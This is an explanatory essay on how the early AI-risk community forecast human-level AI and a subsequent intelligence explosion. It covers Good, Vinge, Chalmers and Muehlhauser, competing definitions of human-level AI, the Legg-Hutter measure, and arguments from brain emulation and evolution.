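# Forecasts of human-level AI and what would follow it: how the early AI-risk community reasoned

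## The forecast and the people who made it

Around 2010, a small community of researchers and writers concerned with the risks of artificial intelligence (AI) shared a two-step forecast. First, people would build human-level AI, a machine about as capable as a human at nearly all intellectual tasks. Fairly soon after, that machine would lead to superintelligence, an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually every domain of interest. No system at the time came close to human-level AI. The most prominent AI system, IBM's Watson, had just beaten human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* but could do little else.

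Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon set out the forecast in a draft chapter for an academic volume, *The Singularity Hypothesis*. Both worked at the Singularity Institute, a California research group later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Muehlhauser posted drafts for criticism on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI, under the user name lukeprog. The 3 December version, *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft #2* (lukeprog, 2011), begins: "Humans may create human-level artificial intelligence in this century." Muehlhauser and Salamon added that an "intelligence explosion" may follow soon afterwards. The first such machine would set off a series of developments that ends, "fairly rapidly", in systems far more capable than all of biological humanity.

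They promised to argue three things:

- There is a significant probability that people will create human-level AI within a century.
- Human-level AI is likely to lead rather quickly to superintelligence.
- Superintelligence could have very large consequences, and people can act now to shape them.

The forecast discussed here consists of claims about the arrival of human-level AI and what follows it. It does not include what a superintelligence would do to the world or what anyone should do about it.

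Muehlhauser and Salamon also said they would not assume that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would continue, that better hardware would bring better software, or that intelligent machines would be conscious. They wanted to forecast an outcome that many different paths could reach, and compared it to the evolution of eyes and the emergence of markets.

### From Good to Kurzweil

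The idea was about sixty years old by then. In 1949, John von Neumann remarked that automata above a critical level of complexity might build others more capable than themselves. In 1951, Alan Turing suggested that once machines could think, they would soon surpass people. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (lukeprog, 2012) collected both passages in a timeline, along with a 1959 paper in which the statistician I. J. Good wrote of an "explosion" that would begin once people set a good enough machine to designing a better one.

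Later writers quote Good's fuller version, from *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, Good argued, such a machine could design better machines than people can. An intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, and human intelligence would fall far behind. In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers supplied a step that Good had left implicit. People would have designed the first ultraintelligent machine, so a machine better at design than people could design something better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Chalmers added the condition that each machine actually does what it is capable of doing.

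Good's argument depends heavily on his definition of an ultraintelligent machine, which starts far above human level at everything, including design. On how to get there from a machine that merely equals a person, he offered a guess about cost. The computing pioneer B. V. Bowden had said there was no point in building a machine with the intelligence of a man, since people could make human brains more easily by having children. Good replied that if engineers could build such a machine at all, they could probably make it ultraintelligent at double the cost. He gave no figure for how long the explosion would take and did not ask whether each generation of machines would gain as much as the one before, so later authors had to address both questions.

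The sentences around the famous passage have been quoted less consistently. Good opened his paper by declaring that human survival depended on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine, so he wrote as someone who wanted it built. He called it the last invention people need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Chalmers's quotation stops just before that condition. Good also thought it more probable than not that the machine would be built within the twentieth century. He expected the first one to contain vast artificial neural circuitry, a guess that has proved much better than the date.

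Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, gave the idea its popular name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), he told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. He quoted Good's passage, including the condition that the machine be docile, and complained that Good had not followed the idea to its disturbing conclusion, that such a machine would no more be a tool of humans than humans are tools of rabbits. Vinge was much surer of what would follow human-level AI than of whether people could build it. He wrote that most of the controversy was about whether they could, but if they did, he saw "little doubt" that more intelligent machines would come soon after.

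Vinge based his date mainly on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and he described how the forecast could fail. If single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, the machines of 1992 might have had only a ten-billionth of a brain's computing power. Chip design would then become too complicated for anyone to automate, hardware progress would level off, and the runaway would never start.

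Forecasts in the following years also relied heavily on hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) compared estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computing and made a case for expecting superhuman AI in the first third of the twenty-first century. In 2005, the inventor Ray Kurzweil popularised the word "singularity" with *The Singularity Is Near*. According to Bostrom (2009), Kurzweil extrapolated exponential trends in several high-tech fields to predict a singularity before the middle of the century.

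Kurzweil and Good reasoned differently, though the word "singularity" is applied to both arguments. Kurzweil relied on technology in general continuing to speed up, while Good relied on a loop in which machines design machines. That loop could run even if every other trend had levelled off. Chalmers reserved the word "singularity" for Good's loop. Muehlhauser and Salamon also followed Good rather than Kurzweil, so they did not need Moore's law.

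### The groups and their reasons

In 1970 Good called for an association to study what ultraintelligent machines would mean, and hoped for a thorough discussion of the safeguards by 1980. That discussion came later than he hoped. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Brian Atkins and Sabine Atkins founded the Singularity Institute on 27 July 2000. Its official purpose for the first six years was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence", so the founders meant to bring the forecast about. Between 2000 and 2003, according to the same chronology, Yudkowsky came to realise that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality, which added a warning to the forecast but left its two steps unchanged.

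The institute moved to the San Francisco Bay Area in 2005, and the investor Peter Thiel led a campaign that matched donations up to $100,000. From 2006 to 2012 the institute held a yearly conference, the Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky wrote a long series of essays on reasoning, first on the blog Overcoming Bias and then on LessWrong. The essays drew many of the readers who later argued about AI on LessWrong. Muehlhauser became the institute's executive director in 2011.

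The other centre was the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. In *How can I reduce existential risk from AI?*, a LessWrong guide for people who want to help, the Singularity Institute probably ranks first among the groups building a movement around AI risk, and Bostrom's institute second.

Few academics outside these circles took part. Chalmers observed in 2010 that the discussion since Good had taken place mostly in internet forums, popular books and the Singularity Institute's workshops, and he suspected that its speculative flavour had put scholars off. His own paper grew out of an invitation to speak at the 2009 Summit. The people who shared the forecast had read the same few texts and commented on each other's drafts, so agreement among ten of them was much weaker evidence than ten separate inquiries reaching the same result.

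The forecast mattered to them because of the stakes. Good wrote in 1970 that even if the chance of an early ultraintelligent machine was small, the repercussions would be so enormous, good or bad, that it was not too soon to think about it. Chalmers's examples of such repercussions included a cure for all known diseases, an end to poverty, and the end of the human race. He too concluded that "even a small chance" was reason enough to study the matter. For anyone who reasons this way, the forecast only has to be likely enough to justify the effort of studying it, and when the stakes are this large, a low probability is enough.

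### What the wording commits an author to

That low bar helps explain the opening sentence of the 2011 draft and the complaint it drew. A LessWrong user called lessdazed quoted the line about human-level AI in this century and replied, "This sentence says so little." The user suggested saying instead that many experts believe humans may create human-level AI as early as this century, and asked why the authors had picked this century at all.

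The complaint is fair. "May" rules out only impossibility. A person who gives human-level AI a 1 per cent chance by 2100 can agree with the sentence, and so can a person who gives it 99 per cent, and no outcome in 2100 will show that either was wrong to agree. The proposed replacement adds something readers could check, which is what experts believe, but it turns a statement about AI into a statement about opinion and still contains "may". An earlier *Intelligence Explosion analysis draft* had already supported the same sentence with citations, including a survey of AI researchers. Readers could consult those sources, but they still could not learn from them how likely Muehlhauser and Salamon themselves thought the event was.

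Further down, the draft has "a significant probability", and the finished 2012 chapter has "a substantial chance". Both phrases are stronger than "may", since nobody would call a one-in-a-thousand chance substantial. The minimum probability they imply is still vague and depends on the purpose. Ten per cent is a substantial chance of a bridge collapsing but a poor chance of catching a train. Deciding whether to pay for safety research is closer to the bridge case, so an author could defend "substantial" at ten per cent or at fifty. The word does not mean "more likely than not", although a quick reader may well take it that way.

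"Fairly rapidly" is similarly vague about time. It could mean thirty days or thirty years, and a government would prepare quite differently for each. Vinge wondered about the state of the world a month or two, or a day or two, after the event. Chalmers at least stated what he meant, so readers can hold him to it. He stipulated that "soon after" meant within decades, while allowing that "within years" would not be unreasonable. For the first step, he defined "before long" as within centuries, and put his own credence in human-level AI before 2100 at somewhere over one half.

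Even a numerical forecast is hard to refute with a single outcome. Good's "more probable than not" could mean 51 per cent, and if the event doesn't happen, that is only weak evidence against a 51 per cent forecast. But a number lets readers compare the forecast with those of other forecasters and with the same person's other forecasts.

Muehlhauser did not always write so cautiously. In *So You Want to Save the World*, an appeal for people and money from about the same time, he wrote that the creation of superintelligence this century "will determine the future of our planet", where his scholarly draft used "may". He told most readers that the best way to help was to donate to a group such as the Singularity Institute or the Future of Humanity Institute. One reader replied, "You sound awfully certain of that." The difference in wording is not evidence against the forecast, but it is a reason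 not to treat the community's slogans as its estimates.

### Multiplying the two steps

The careful and careless wordings both leave out how the two steps combine. The second step is conditional, since it concerns what happens *if* human-level AI arrives. In probability notation, P(A) is the probability of an event A, and P(B | A) is the conditional probability that B happens given that A has happened.

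Take a bag with three red marbles and two blue ones, and draw two without putting the first one back. The chance that the first marble is red is 3/5. If it is red, two reds remain among four marbles, so the chance that the second is also red is 2/4, or one half. The chance of drawing two reds is 3/5 × 1/2 = 3/10. In general:

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B | A)

Suppose, using made-up numbers, that someone gives human-level AI a 60 per cent chance of arriving by 2100, and superintelligence a 60 per cent chance of following within thirty years if that happens. Each step is more likely than not, but the chance of both is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. A reader who sees an essay call each step "likely" can easily conclude that the whole forecast is likely, even though the essay's own odds don't support that.

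The rule also helps identify which step people disagree about. A sceptic who thinks human-level AI has only a 10 per cent chance this century may still agree with Vinge that more intelligent machines would almost certainly follow it. If the sceptic gives that second step a 90 per cent chance, the chance of both is 9 per cent. This sceptic disagrees with Vinge only about whether anyone will build human-level AI, and evidence about self-improving machines will not settle that.

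Muehlhauser and Salamon promised to avoid what they called the "if and then" fallacy, in which a writer opens with an improbable *if* and some paragraphs later treats it as a fact. A page earlier in their draft, they had come close to doing this themselves by writing that the singularity "is of great practical interest". In response, lessdazed called the wording "dark arts", LessWrong slang for persuading people by unfair means, and asked them to change "is" to "would be".

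## What "human-level" and "far above human" mean

Two people can give very different odds on human-level AI if one pictures a machine that does an ordinary office job and the other pictures one that wins a Nobel Prize. Several early writers saw this problem and wrote down a test for human-level AI, but they didn't all use the same one.

Chalmers set three levels:

- AI is at least as intelligent as an average human.
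- AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human.
- AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse.

Chalmers uses two premises to get from human-level AI to superintelligence. One goes from human-level AI (AI) to AI above human level (AI+), and the other from AI+ to AI far above human level (AI++). He fixed the human standard at present-day people, so the bar does not rise if people later improve themselves. He also measured intelligence purely by behaviour, so philosophers who hold, as John Searle did, that a machine could copy human behaviour without understanding anything can still agree that a machine is AI++.

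### Testing machines by the jobs they can do

In *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) reported a survey of experts from 2012 and 2013. They had avoided the phrase "human-level" because they found it elusive and expected some experts to resist it. Instead, they coined "high-level machine intelligence" (HLMI) for a machine that "can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human was. Müller and Bostrom later conceded that they should perhaps have explained "most" too, since a machine might be able to do most of the professions on a list but not the few that employ most people.

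The phrase "typical human" is also a problem because a typical human cannot fly an airliner or take out an appendix, so a machine that can't do these things either would match a typical human at both jobs. In the survey, the phrase presumably meant a typical pilot and a typical surgeon. Muehlhauser made this explicit in a 2016 study of AI timelines for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation. His version of HLMI must do at least as well as the median-skilled paid worker in 95 per cent of the occupations that the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lists. The machine is allowed up to six months of training and can cost up to 10,000 times as much as the worker. That cost limit is generous, since a machine replacing a worker on $50,000 a year could cost $500 million a year.

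He suggested changing these numbers to suit the question. Someone studying the job market could ask when machines will be able to do 70 per cent of occupations, with a year's training, at the same cost as a human worker. Someone worried about losing control of AI could ignore most jobs and ask when a machine will match the 90th-percentile worker in fields such as AI research, computer security and negotiation, at any cost. That machine could arrive while people are still employed in other jobs, such as waiting tables.

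Definitions of superintelligence also vary. In 1998 Bostrom defined it as an intellect much smarter than the best human minds "in practically every field", including scientific creativity, wisdom and social skills. His 2014 definition, which Müller and Bostrom quote, requires performance far beyond that of humans in "virtually all domains of interest". But they asked their survey respondents about a machine that greatly surpasses every human in *most* professions. This is an easier test, because a machine could pass it and still be poor at a large minority of jobs. The survey's answers are therefore not forecasts of superintelligence in the 2014 sense.

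### Intelligence as reaching goals

Muehlhauser and Salamon defined intelligence as efficient cross-domain optimization, where optimization means steering the world towards outcomes the agent prefers. They built on *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which Legg and Hutter collected psychologists' definitions of intelligence and looked for what they shared. Most described an individual who deals with an environment, succeeds at some goal, and copes with unforeseeable situations. Legg and Hutter condensed this into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments."

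Their mathematical version gives every agent π a score between 0 and 1:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the total reward the agent can expect in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that reproduces that environment. An environment with a 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024, and one with a 20-bit program gets about 1/1,000,000, so simple environments count most.

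One of their example environments is a game in which the agent guesses how many of two tossed coins will show heads and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best guess is always one, which wins half the time. If each coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time, guessing one wins only 18 per cent of the time and guessing two wins 81 per cent. An agent that notices the bias and switches to guessing two earns more and so scores higher.

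*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) ranks this definition among those closest to consensus. It has a serious gap for forecasting, because it doesn't show where humans fall on its scale. No general procedure can compute K, so nobody can work out a person's exact score. In *Can Intelligence Explode?*, Hutter (2012) doubted that humans are already close to the top but could not rule it out.

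The scale also limits what "far above human" can mean. If people score 0.02 and the maximum is 1, nothing can score more than fifty times as much as people do. Hutter pointed out that replacing a score I with 1/(1 − I) stretches the scale. Scores of 0.9, 0.99 and 0.999 then become 10, 100 and 1,000, so tiny gains look like an explosion even though the machines are the same. Chalmers accepted a similar point about his own argument, which works only for measures that fit people's ordinary sense of how intelligent something is.

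The word "efficient" in Muehlhauser and Salamon's version means that if two agents reach the same goals equally well, the one that uses fewer resources is more intelligent. *Universal Intelligence* does not penalise an agent for using a lot of computing power, and AIXI, the theoretical agent with the highest possible score on its measure, would need an infinite amount. The word "cross-domain" excludes machines like Deep Blue, which could only play chess.

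### How the test changes the date

Forecasts of human-level AI can depend heavily on the test used to define it. In a survey that Müller and Bostrom summarise, Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel asked 21 enthusiasts at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence when AI would have a 50 per cent chance of passing each of three tests. The median answer was 2030 for a third-grade school exam, which nine-year-olds take, and 2040 for the Turing test, in which a machine must pass for a person in conversation. For research worthy of a Nobel Prize, it was 2045.

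Wording alone can produce much larger gaps. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a 2023 survey whose combined forecast gave a 50 per cent chance of unaided machines outperforming humans at every task by 2047, but put the same chance of "full automation of labor" at 2116. The automation question was about when it would be feasible, whether or not anyone adopted it. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that beat people at every task could also do every occupation, and the second date should be no later than the first. The 69-year difference suggests that many respondents had no settled forecast and reacted to what each question brought to mind. A precise definition helps readers interpret an answer, but it cannot make up for a respondent not having thought the question through.

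### Speed, intelligence and accelerating change

Chalmers treated speed and intelligence as separate, so a machine that only runs faster has not become more intelligent. He distinguished an intelligence explosion, in which machines design more intelligent machines, from a speed explosion, in which machines design faster hardware and then run on it, which lets them design the next hardware sooner. The AI researcher Ray Solomonoff set out the speed argument in 1985, and Yudkowsky summarized it in a few lines in 1996.

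Suppose that doubling the speed of computers takes two years of design work. When AI designers first match human speed, they need two calendar years for a doubling. They then move to the new chips and think twice as fast, so the next two years' worth of work takes them one calendar year. The doubling after that takes six months. The total time in years is:

S = 2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ...

Halving every term gives S/2 = 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ..., which is the original series without its first term, 2. So S − S/2 = 2, and S = 4. Infinitely many doublings would fit into four years. After ten of them the machines would be 1,024 times as fast, with less than a day and a half of the four years left.

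Chalmers acknowledged that physics rules out infinite speed, but thought the process might still run far past human speed. Manufacturing could slow it much earlier. If each generation of chips also needs six months in a factory, however fast its designers think, the times between doublings become 2.5, 1.5, 1 and 0.75 years, and approach half a year without falling below it. Their sum then has no limit, and speed ends up doubling about every six months. Yudkowsky's article is now labelled "obsolete", and he no longer endorses its argument from hardware trends.

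Either explosion could happen without the other. A speed explosion alone might produce a mind that does a thousand days' thinking in a day but has no ideas beyond those of an ordinary person. Hutter imagined a simulated world whose inhabitants and surroundings all speed up at the same rate. The inhabitants would notice only that the outside world seemed to slow down. Chalmers also combined the two explosions, with each machine designing a successor that is twice as fast and 10 per cent more intelligent. After ten generations, the machines would be 1,024 times as fast and about 2.6 times as intelligent.

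In practice, speed and intelligence are harder to separate. If an agent speeds up but its environment doesn't, it has longer to think before each decision, and Hutter argued that its decisions should improve. A chess program, for example, usually finds better moves when it searches for longer. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's 2014 book, discusses the book's three forms of superintelligence: speed, collective and quality. An ordinary mind running a million times faster than normal could therefore be superintelligent by Bostrom's definition without even being AI+ by Chalmers's.

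Kurzweil's accelerating change is a different idea from the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky complained on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's blog (2007) that people kept mashing such ideas into "Singularity paste". The strong version of accelerating change claims that technology follows smooth curves, so new developments can be dated fairly precisely. In a strong intelligence explosion, progress speeds up once machines smarter than people do the designing, so the old curves no longer hold. Anyone who extends Moore's law through the arrival of such machines to predict the world of 2099 has assumed that the explosion will not happen.

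### Three hard cases

Watson is the easiest of the three to classify, because its skill at *Jeopardy!* was too narrow to meet any definition that requires breadth, including HLMI and Chalmers's AI.

A faithful emulation of an average person's brain is AI by Chalmers's definition, since it is as intelligent as an average human. But it may fail Muehlhauser's version of HLMI, because an average person cannot become a competent surgeon in six months. If the same emulation runs twenty times as fast, it can fit ten years of study into those six months and might pass without being any more intelligent. More accurate emulation would not produce AI+, because even a perfect copy of the most intelligent person alive would only equal that person. To reach AI+, someone would have to modify the copy or use it to find another method.

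By late 2026 the leading AI systems scored so close to full marks on some hard benchmarks that those tests no longer measured progress, but they still failed others. They easily meet the lowest standard in the 2009 survey, the third-grade exam. They do not meet Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, because "virtually all domains" leaves little room for failures. They also do not meet Muehlhauser's version of HLMI, which requires the ability to do 95 per cent of listed occupations, because software cannot do physical work such as fitting pipes or lifting patients.

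A definition of human-level AI can leave out physical work and still be demanding. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) used a definition of artificial general intelligence that covers only mainly non-physical occupations but requires the machine to beat the 90th-percentile professional in every one of them. In April and May 2026, the median expert on its panel expected this in 2050, assuming it happens before 2100. Most of the panel evidently did not think any existing system was close. Benchmark scores are weak evidence for or against that view, because a profession involves much more than answering exam questions.

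For Chalmers's AI there is no verdict, because the answer depends on how one averages. Take made-up scores on two tests:

| | Mathematics | Everyday planning | Average, equal weights | Average, planning counts double |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | 99 | 20 | 59.5 | 46.3 |
| Average person | 10 | 90 | 50 | 63.3 |

The machine scores above the average human when the weights are equal, but well below when planning gets double weight. *Universal Intelligence* specifies the weights, but nobody can calculate the resulting score, and the paper doesn't define a threshold for human level.

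Muehlhauser had expected this kind of unevenness. He wrote that by the time a machine reaches human level at the last occupation on any forecaster's list, it will probably be vastly superhuman at many or most of the others. A single date for "human-level AI" therefore leaves out what may be a long period in which machines are far better than people at some things and worse at others.

### If intelligence is not one quantity

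Machines with uneven abilities support an old objection, that intelligence is not a single thing that a machine can have more or less of. The philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk in New York and attacked it in a piece on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET). He complained that intelligence is notoriously hard to define and even harder to measure, and that without a measure nobody could tell AI from AI+ or AI++.

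Many psychologists would reply that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and that the shared factor behind this correlation, called *g*, is general intelligence. Legg and Hutter noted that *g* is compatible with separate talents, so a person can have a high *g* and also be especially musical. But the correlation comes from testing humans. Chalmers conceded that it might not hold in artificial systems, and a machine that excels at hard mathematics but fails easier tests is good evidence that it doesn't.

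He answered by restating the argument without the word "intelligence". The argument needs a self-amplifying capacity G, such as programming ability, meaning that systems with more G can create systems with still more. It also needs a capacity H that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, which rises when G rises far enough. If people can build a machine with more G than they have, G will explode and H will rise too, unless a defeater (a disaster, a lack of will or active prevention) stops this.

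Pigliucci had heard a version of this at the talk and dismissed G as an unspecified quantity. In his 2010 paper Chalmers gave a formal definition. Write G(x) for the amount of the capacity that system x has, and G′(x) for the highest G of any system that x could create. G is self-amplifying, starting from people, on two conditions:

- People can create a system with more G than they have, so G′(people) > G(people).
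- If one system in the line that follows has r times as much G as another, its G′ is also at least r times as large.

Suppose people build a machine with r times their own G, where r is more than 1. By the second condition, the best system this machine can build has at least r times the machine's own G. The same holds for every successor, so after n generations G is at least rⁿ times the human level. A hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations if r is 1.1 and at most seven if r is 2.

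H need not grow as fast as G, as long as a large enough increase in G can bring about any given level of H. Some capacities may not meet even this condition. For example, programming ability could increase enormously while wisdom stayed the same. Chalmers suggested a way around this for capacities such as happiness, since better designers may be better at creating happy systems even if they are not happier themselves.

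The restatement answers the complaint about the word "intelligence", since G can be a narrower capacity that people know how to test. It does not show that any real capacity meets the second condition, which is a more general form of the proportionality thesis. It also makes the explosion less dependent on human-level AI. Chalmers noted that a system far below human level overall could in principle start the process if it were good enough at designing better systems, though he thought it was not obvious that such systems would exist. For anyone who takes that possibility seriously, a machine's skill at AI research matters more than its average performance across all human jobs.

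## Why human-level AI was thought possible

In 2010 nobody knew how to build a machine with the general abilities of a person, so anyone arguing that it would eventually be done had to start from things that already existed. Chalmers started from the human brain, which engineers might copy, and from evolution, which produced that brain without any plan.

### Copying the brain

To emulate a brain, in Chalmers's sense, is to simulate its internal processes in enough detail to reproduce roughly how it behaves. His emulation argument has three premises:

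- The human brain is a machine.
- People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
- If people emulate it, there will be AI.

If all three are true, there will be human-level AI before long, unless a defeater prevents it.

Chalmers used "machine" to mean a complex system whose parts obey laws and interact according to laws. Every other organ seems to be a machine in this sense, and he saw no reason to think the brain was different. A Cartesian dualist would disagree, holding that something nonphysical, such as consciousness, helps to steer the brain. If nobody can copy or create that nonphysical part, human-level AI may be impossible. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness, but he found little evidence for this strong version. He did not consider the matter entirely settled.

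To support the premise about capacity, Chalmers argued that a computer can simulate physical processes as closely as anyone likes. This shows only that emulation is possible in principle. Simulating a brain atom by atom would take too much computation, so a practical emulation needs a coarser description, perhaps of neurons and their connections, that still includes everything relevant to behaviour. Arkady Plotnitsky, who works in cultural studies, objected that the brain may be too complex to emulate so soon. In a later reply to 26 commentaries, Chalmers allowed three centuries. He thought people would probably be able to simulate individual cells and their connections very well by 2100. He thought a second century should be enough to add whatever else matters inside neurons, and he allowed a third for the body and its surroundings. He admitted that these "seat-of-the-pants estimates are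 not science".

The AI researcher Igor Aleksander worried that designers would need complete knowledge of their own minds before they could build a better one. Copying a brain doesn't require that knowledge, just as a person can photocopy a page in a language they cannot read. Chalmers thought theoretical understanding might come later, from experiments on the finished emulation.

### Gödel's theorem and the quantum brain

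The philosopher J. R. Lucas used a theorem of mathematical logic to argue that minds are not machines. A formal system is a set of assumptions with rules for deriving statements from them. Kurt Gödel showed how to take any consistent formal system that can do simple arithmetic and write a sentence that amounts to "this system cannot prove this sentence". If the system proved the sentence, the sentence would be false. So a consistent system cannot prove it, which means that the sentence is true.

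Lucas (1961) argued in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* that every machine with definite rules corresponds to a formal system. Each machine therefore has a Gödel sentence that it cannot produce as true, although a person can see that it is. Engineers could add the missing sentence to the machine's assumptions, but that would create a different machine with its own Gödel sentence.

A person can see that the sentence is true only by knowing that the system is consistent, and most critics object to this step. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Lucas-Penrose Argument about Gödel’s Theorem* collects their replies. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are such systems, they cannot prove theirs either. Krajewski (2020) accepts this conclusion but rejects Lucas's. Paul Benacerraf added that the system in a human head might be so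 complicated that nobody could write down its Gödel sentence. Lucas replied that people reject contradictions when they notice them, so human inconsistencies are mistakes rather than a policy. That seems true, but a machine could also make mistakes and correct them.

In 1994 the physicist Roger Penrose offered a new version of the argument, which assumes that people know their own mathematical reasoning to be sound. The AI researcher Drew McDermott answered with the example of Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood showed that it was wrong. Penrose replied that only the results mathematicians regard as "unassailably true" count, but McDermott found this too vague.

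Even if Lucas is right, his conclusion barely affects the forecast. He allowed that a machine might do better than a human mind in nearly every respect, and called the question it could not answer "rather niggling, even trivial". A machine that failed only on its own Gödel sentence would easily be as intelligent as an average human. Lucas also accepted that a sufficiently complicated construction might one day have a mind of its own, though he would have said that its builders had then created a mind and not a machine.

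Penrose held that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, which would rule out emulating it with ordinary software. Chalmers replied that AI need not be a computer program, and that if brains use such processes, engineers might build devices that use them too. Human-level AI would then still be possible, but progress in ordinary computing would be a poor guide to when it will come. But the evidence for Penrose's physics is thin. The critic Stanley Klein pointed out that the brain is warm and that its proteins vibrate in an enormous number of ways, which makes quantum effects on neurons hard to find.

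### Rules, bodies and understanding

Hubert Dreyfus, a philosopher who criticised AI research from the 1960s on, denied that the brain works by applying rules to symbols. A program that worked this way might recognise a chair by checking a written list of conditions. Chalmers replied that Dreyfus's view leaves room for connectionist systems, now usually called neural networks, in which many simple units adjust the strength of their connections. Such a network can learn to recognise chairs from examples, without anyone writing a rule. Today's leading AI systems are neural networks, so Dreyfus's objection applies much less to them than to the programs of 1972.

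Some commentators on Chalmers's paper thought AI would lack something else it needed. Francis Heylighen stressed the body, and Chris Nunn stressed culture. Chalmers answered that designers can give AI a robotic body and let it interact with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its surroundings. He conceded that simulating both may take more computing power than simulating a brain alone.

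John Searle and Ned Block argued that a system can behave intelligently without having a mind. Searle imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and answering Chinese questions by following a rulebook. His answers are good, but he understands none of them. Block imagined a machine that looks up a stored reply for every possible conversation. By the same reasoning, an emulated brain might not have a mind, however well it was engineered.

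Chalmers's behavioural definition of intelligence avoids this objection. A machine that designs a new drug has the same effect on the world whether or not it understands chemistry. But under this definition Block's machine counts as intelligent, which many people will find absurd. The argument's conclusion also no longer covers whether an emulation is conscious, or whether a person who moved into one would survive. Chalmers argued separately that a copy of the brain's internal computational structure would be conscious.

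The third premise of the emulation argument also follows almost directly from this definition, since an emulation is a simulation that reproduces human behaviour. Almost all the remaining doubt is about whether people can make one.

### The argument from evolution

Chalmers also argues that since evolution produced human-level intelligence, people can produce AI before long. Engineers should be much faster because, unlike evolution, they can plan. The roboticist Hans Moravec made a comparison with heavier-than-air flight, which birds, bats and insects showed was possible before anyone built an aeroplane.

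Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, separated two ways of using this argument. One proposes that engineers rerun evolution on computers. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that the world's insects have about 10²⁴ neurons in total, and multiplied by ten to allow for all other animals, which gives 10²⁵. A very simple model of a neuron takes about 1,000 operations per second. To fit a billion years of evolution into one year, the simulation must also run a billion times faster than life:

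10²⁵ × 10⁹ × 10³ = 10³⁷ operations per second

The most powerful supercomputer of the time reached 10¹⁶. Computers were becoming ten times as powerful about every 6.7 years, and at that rate the remaining factor of 10²¹ would take about 140 years. Shulman and Bostrom's range with other neuron models is 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴, although the inputs they list give about 10³⁴ at the low end.

Engineers could skip much of this work, since they don't need to evolve a metabolism or an immune system and can select directly for intelligence, which evolution did not. Shulman and Bostrom could not tell whether such shortcuts would save 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten). Saving 25 would close the gap but saving 5 would leave most of it, so the calculation does little to support the plan.

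The other version of the argument from evolution is only that if a blind process found a design for intelligence, such a design can't be extremely hard to find, so clever engineers should find one too. This version doesn't depend on having a supercomputer, but it requires a reason to trust the engineers' ability to find such a design. Anyone confident enough in that ability would expect human-level AI even without the evidence from evolution.

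Both versions also assume that intelligence was not extremely hard to evolve. The mere fact that it evolved on Earth is poor evidence for this. Whether intelligence appears on most planets with life or on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰, anyone who asks the question will find that it evolved on their own planet. Shulman and Bostrom call this an observation selection effect. It is like surveying only lottery winners and finding that every ticket had won.

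### Which evidence survives

How much the effect matters depends on how observers should reason, which is disputed. Suppose a fair coin toss decides how many people wake up in numbered rooms, ten for heads and a thousand for tails. One of them finds she is in one of the first ten rooms. Under the self-sampling assumption, she should reason as if she were a random pick from all the people who exist. Everyone is in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1 per cent are after tails, so her probability for heads is 100/101. If she also accepts the self-indication assumption, her existence already favours tails by 100 to 1, because tails creates 100 times as many people. Her room number favours heads by the same ratio, so the odds are even.

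The self-indication assumption favours, by about 10¹⁰⁰⁰ to 1, the view that intelligence evolves easily, because there would then be that many times more observers like humans. Almost no finding in biology could outweigh this. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that people may object to settling a question about the world with almost no observation of it. Chalmers was fairly sympathetic to the assumption, but it is weak support for a forecast meant to persuade people who don't accept it.

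With self-sampling alone, humans can't infer from their own existence how hard they were to evolve, but they can still learn about it from other evidence. The selection effect guarantees that each step towards human intelligence happened once among human ancestors. Similar developments also happened in other lineages, which the selection effect does not guarantee. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago. Octopuses later developed large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows and elephants also separately evolved impressive intelligence, and a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food from a tube.

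In a set of slides on the subject, Shulman listed three ways to read these cases:

- Human-level intelligence evolves fairly easily.
- Octopuses and crows were easy, but the step from their level to the human level was hard.
- The common ancestor had, by extraordinary luck, a kind of brain that was easy to extend.

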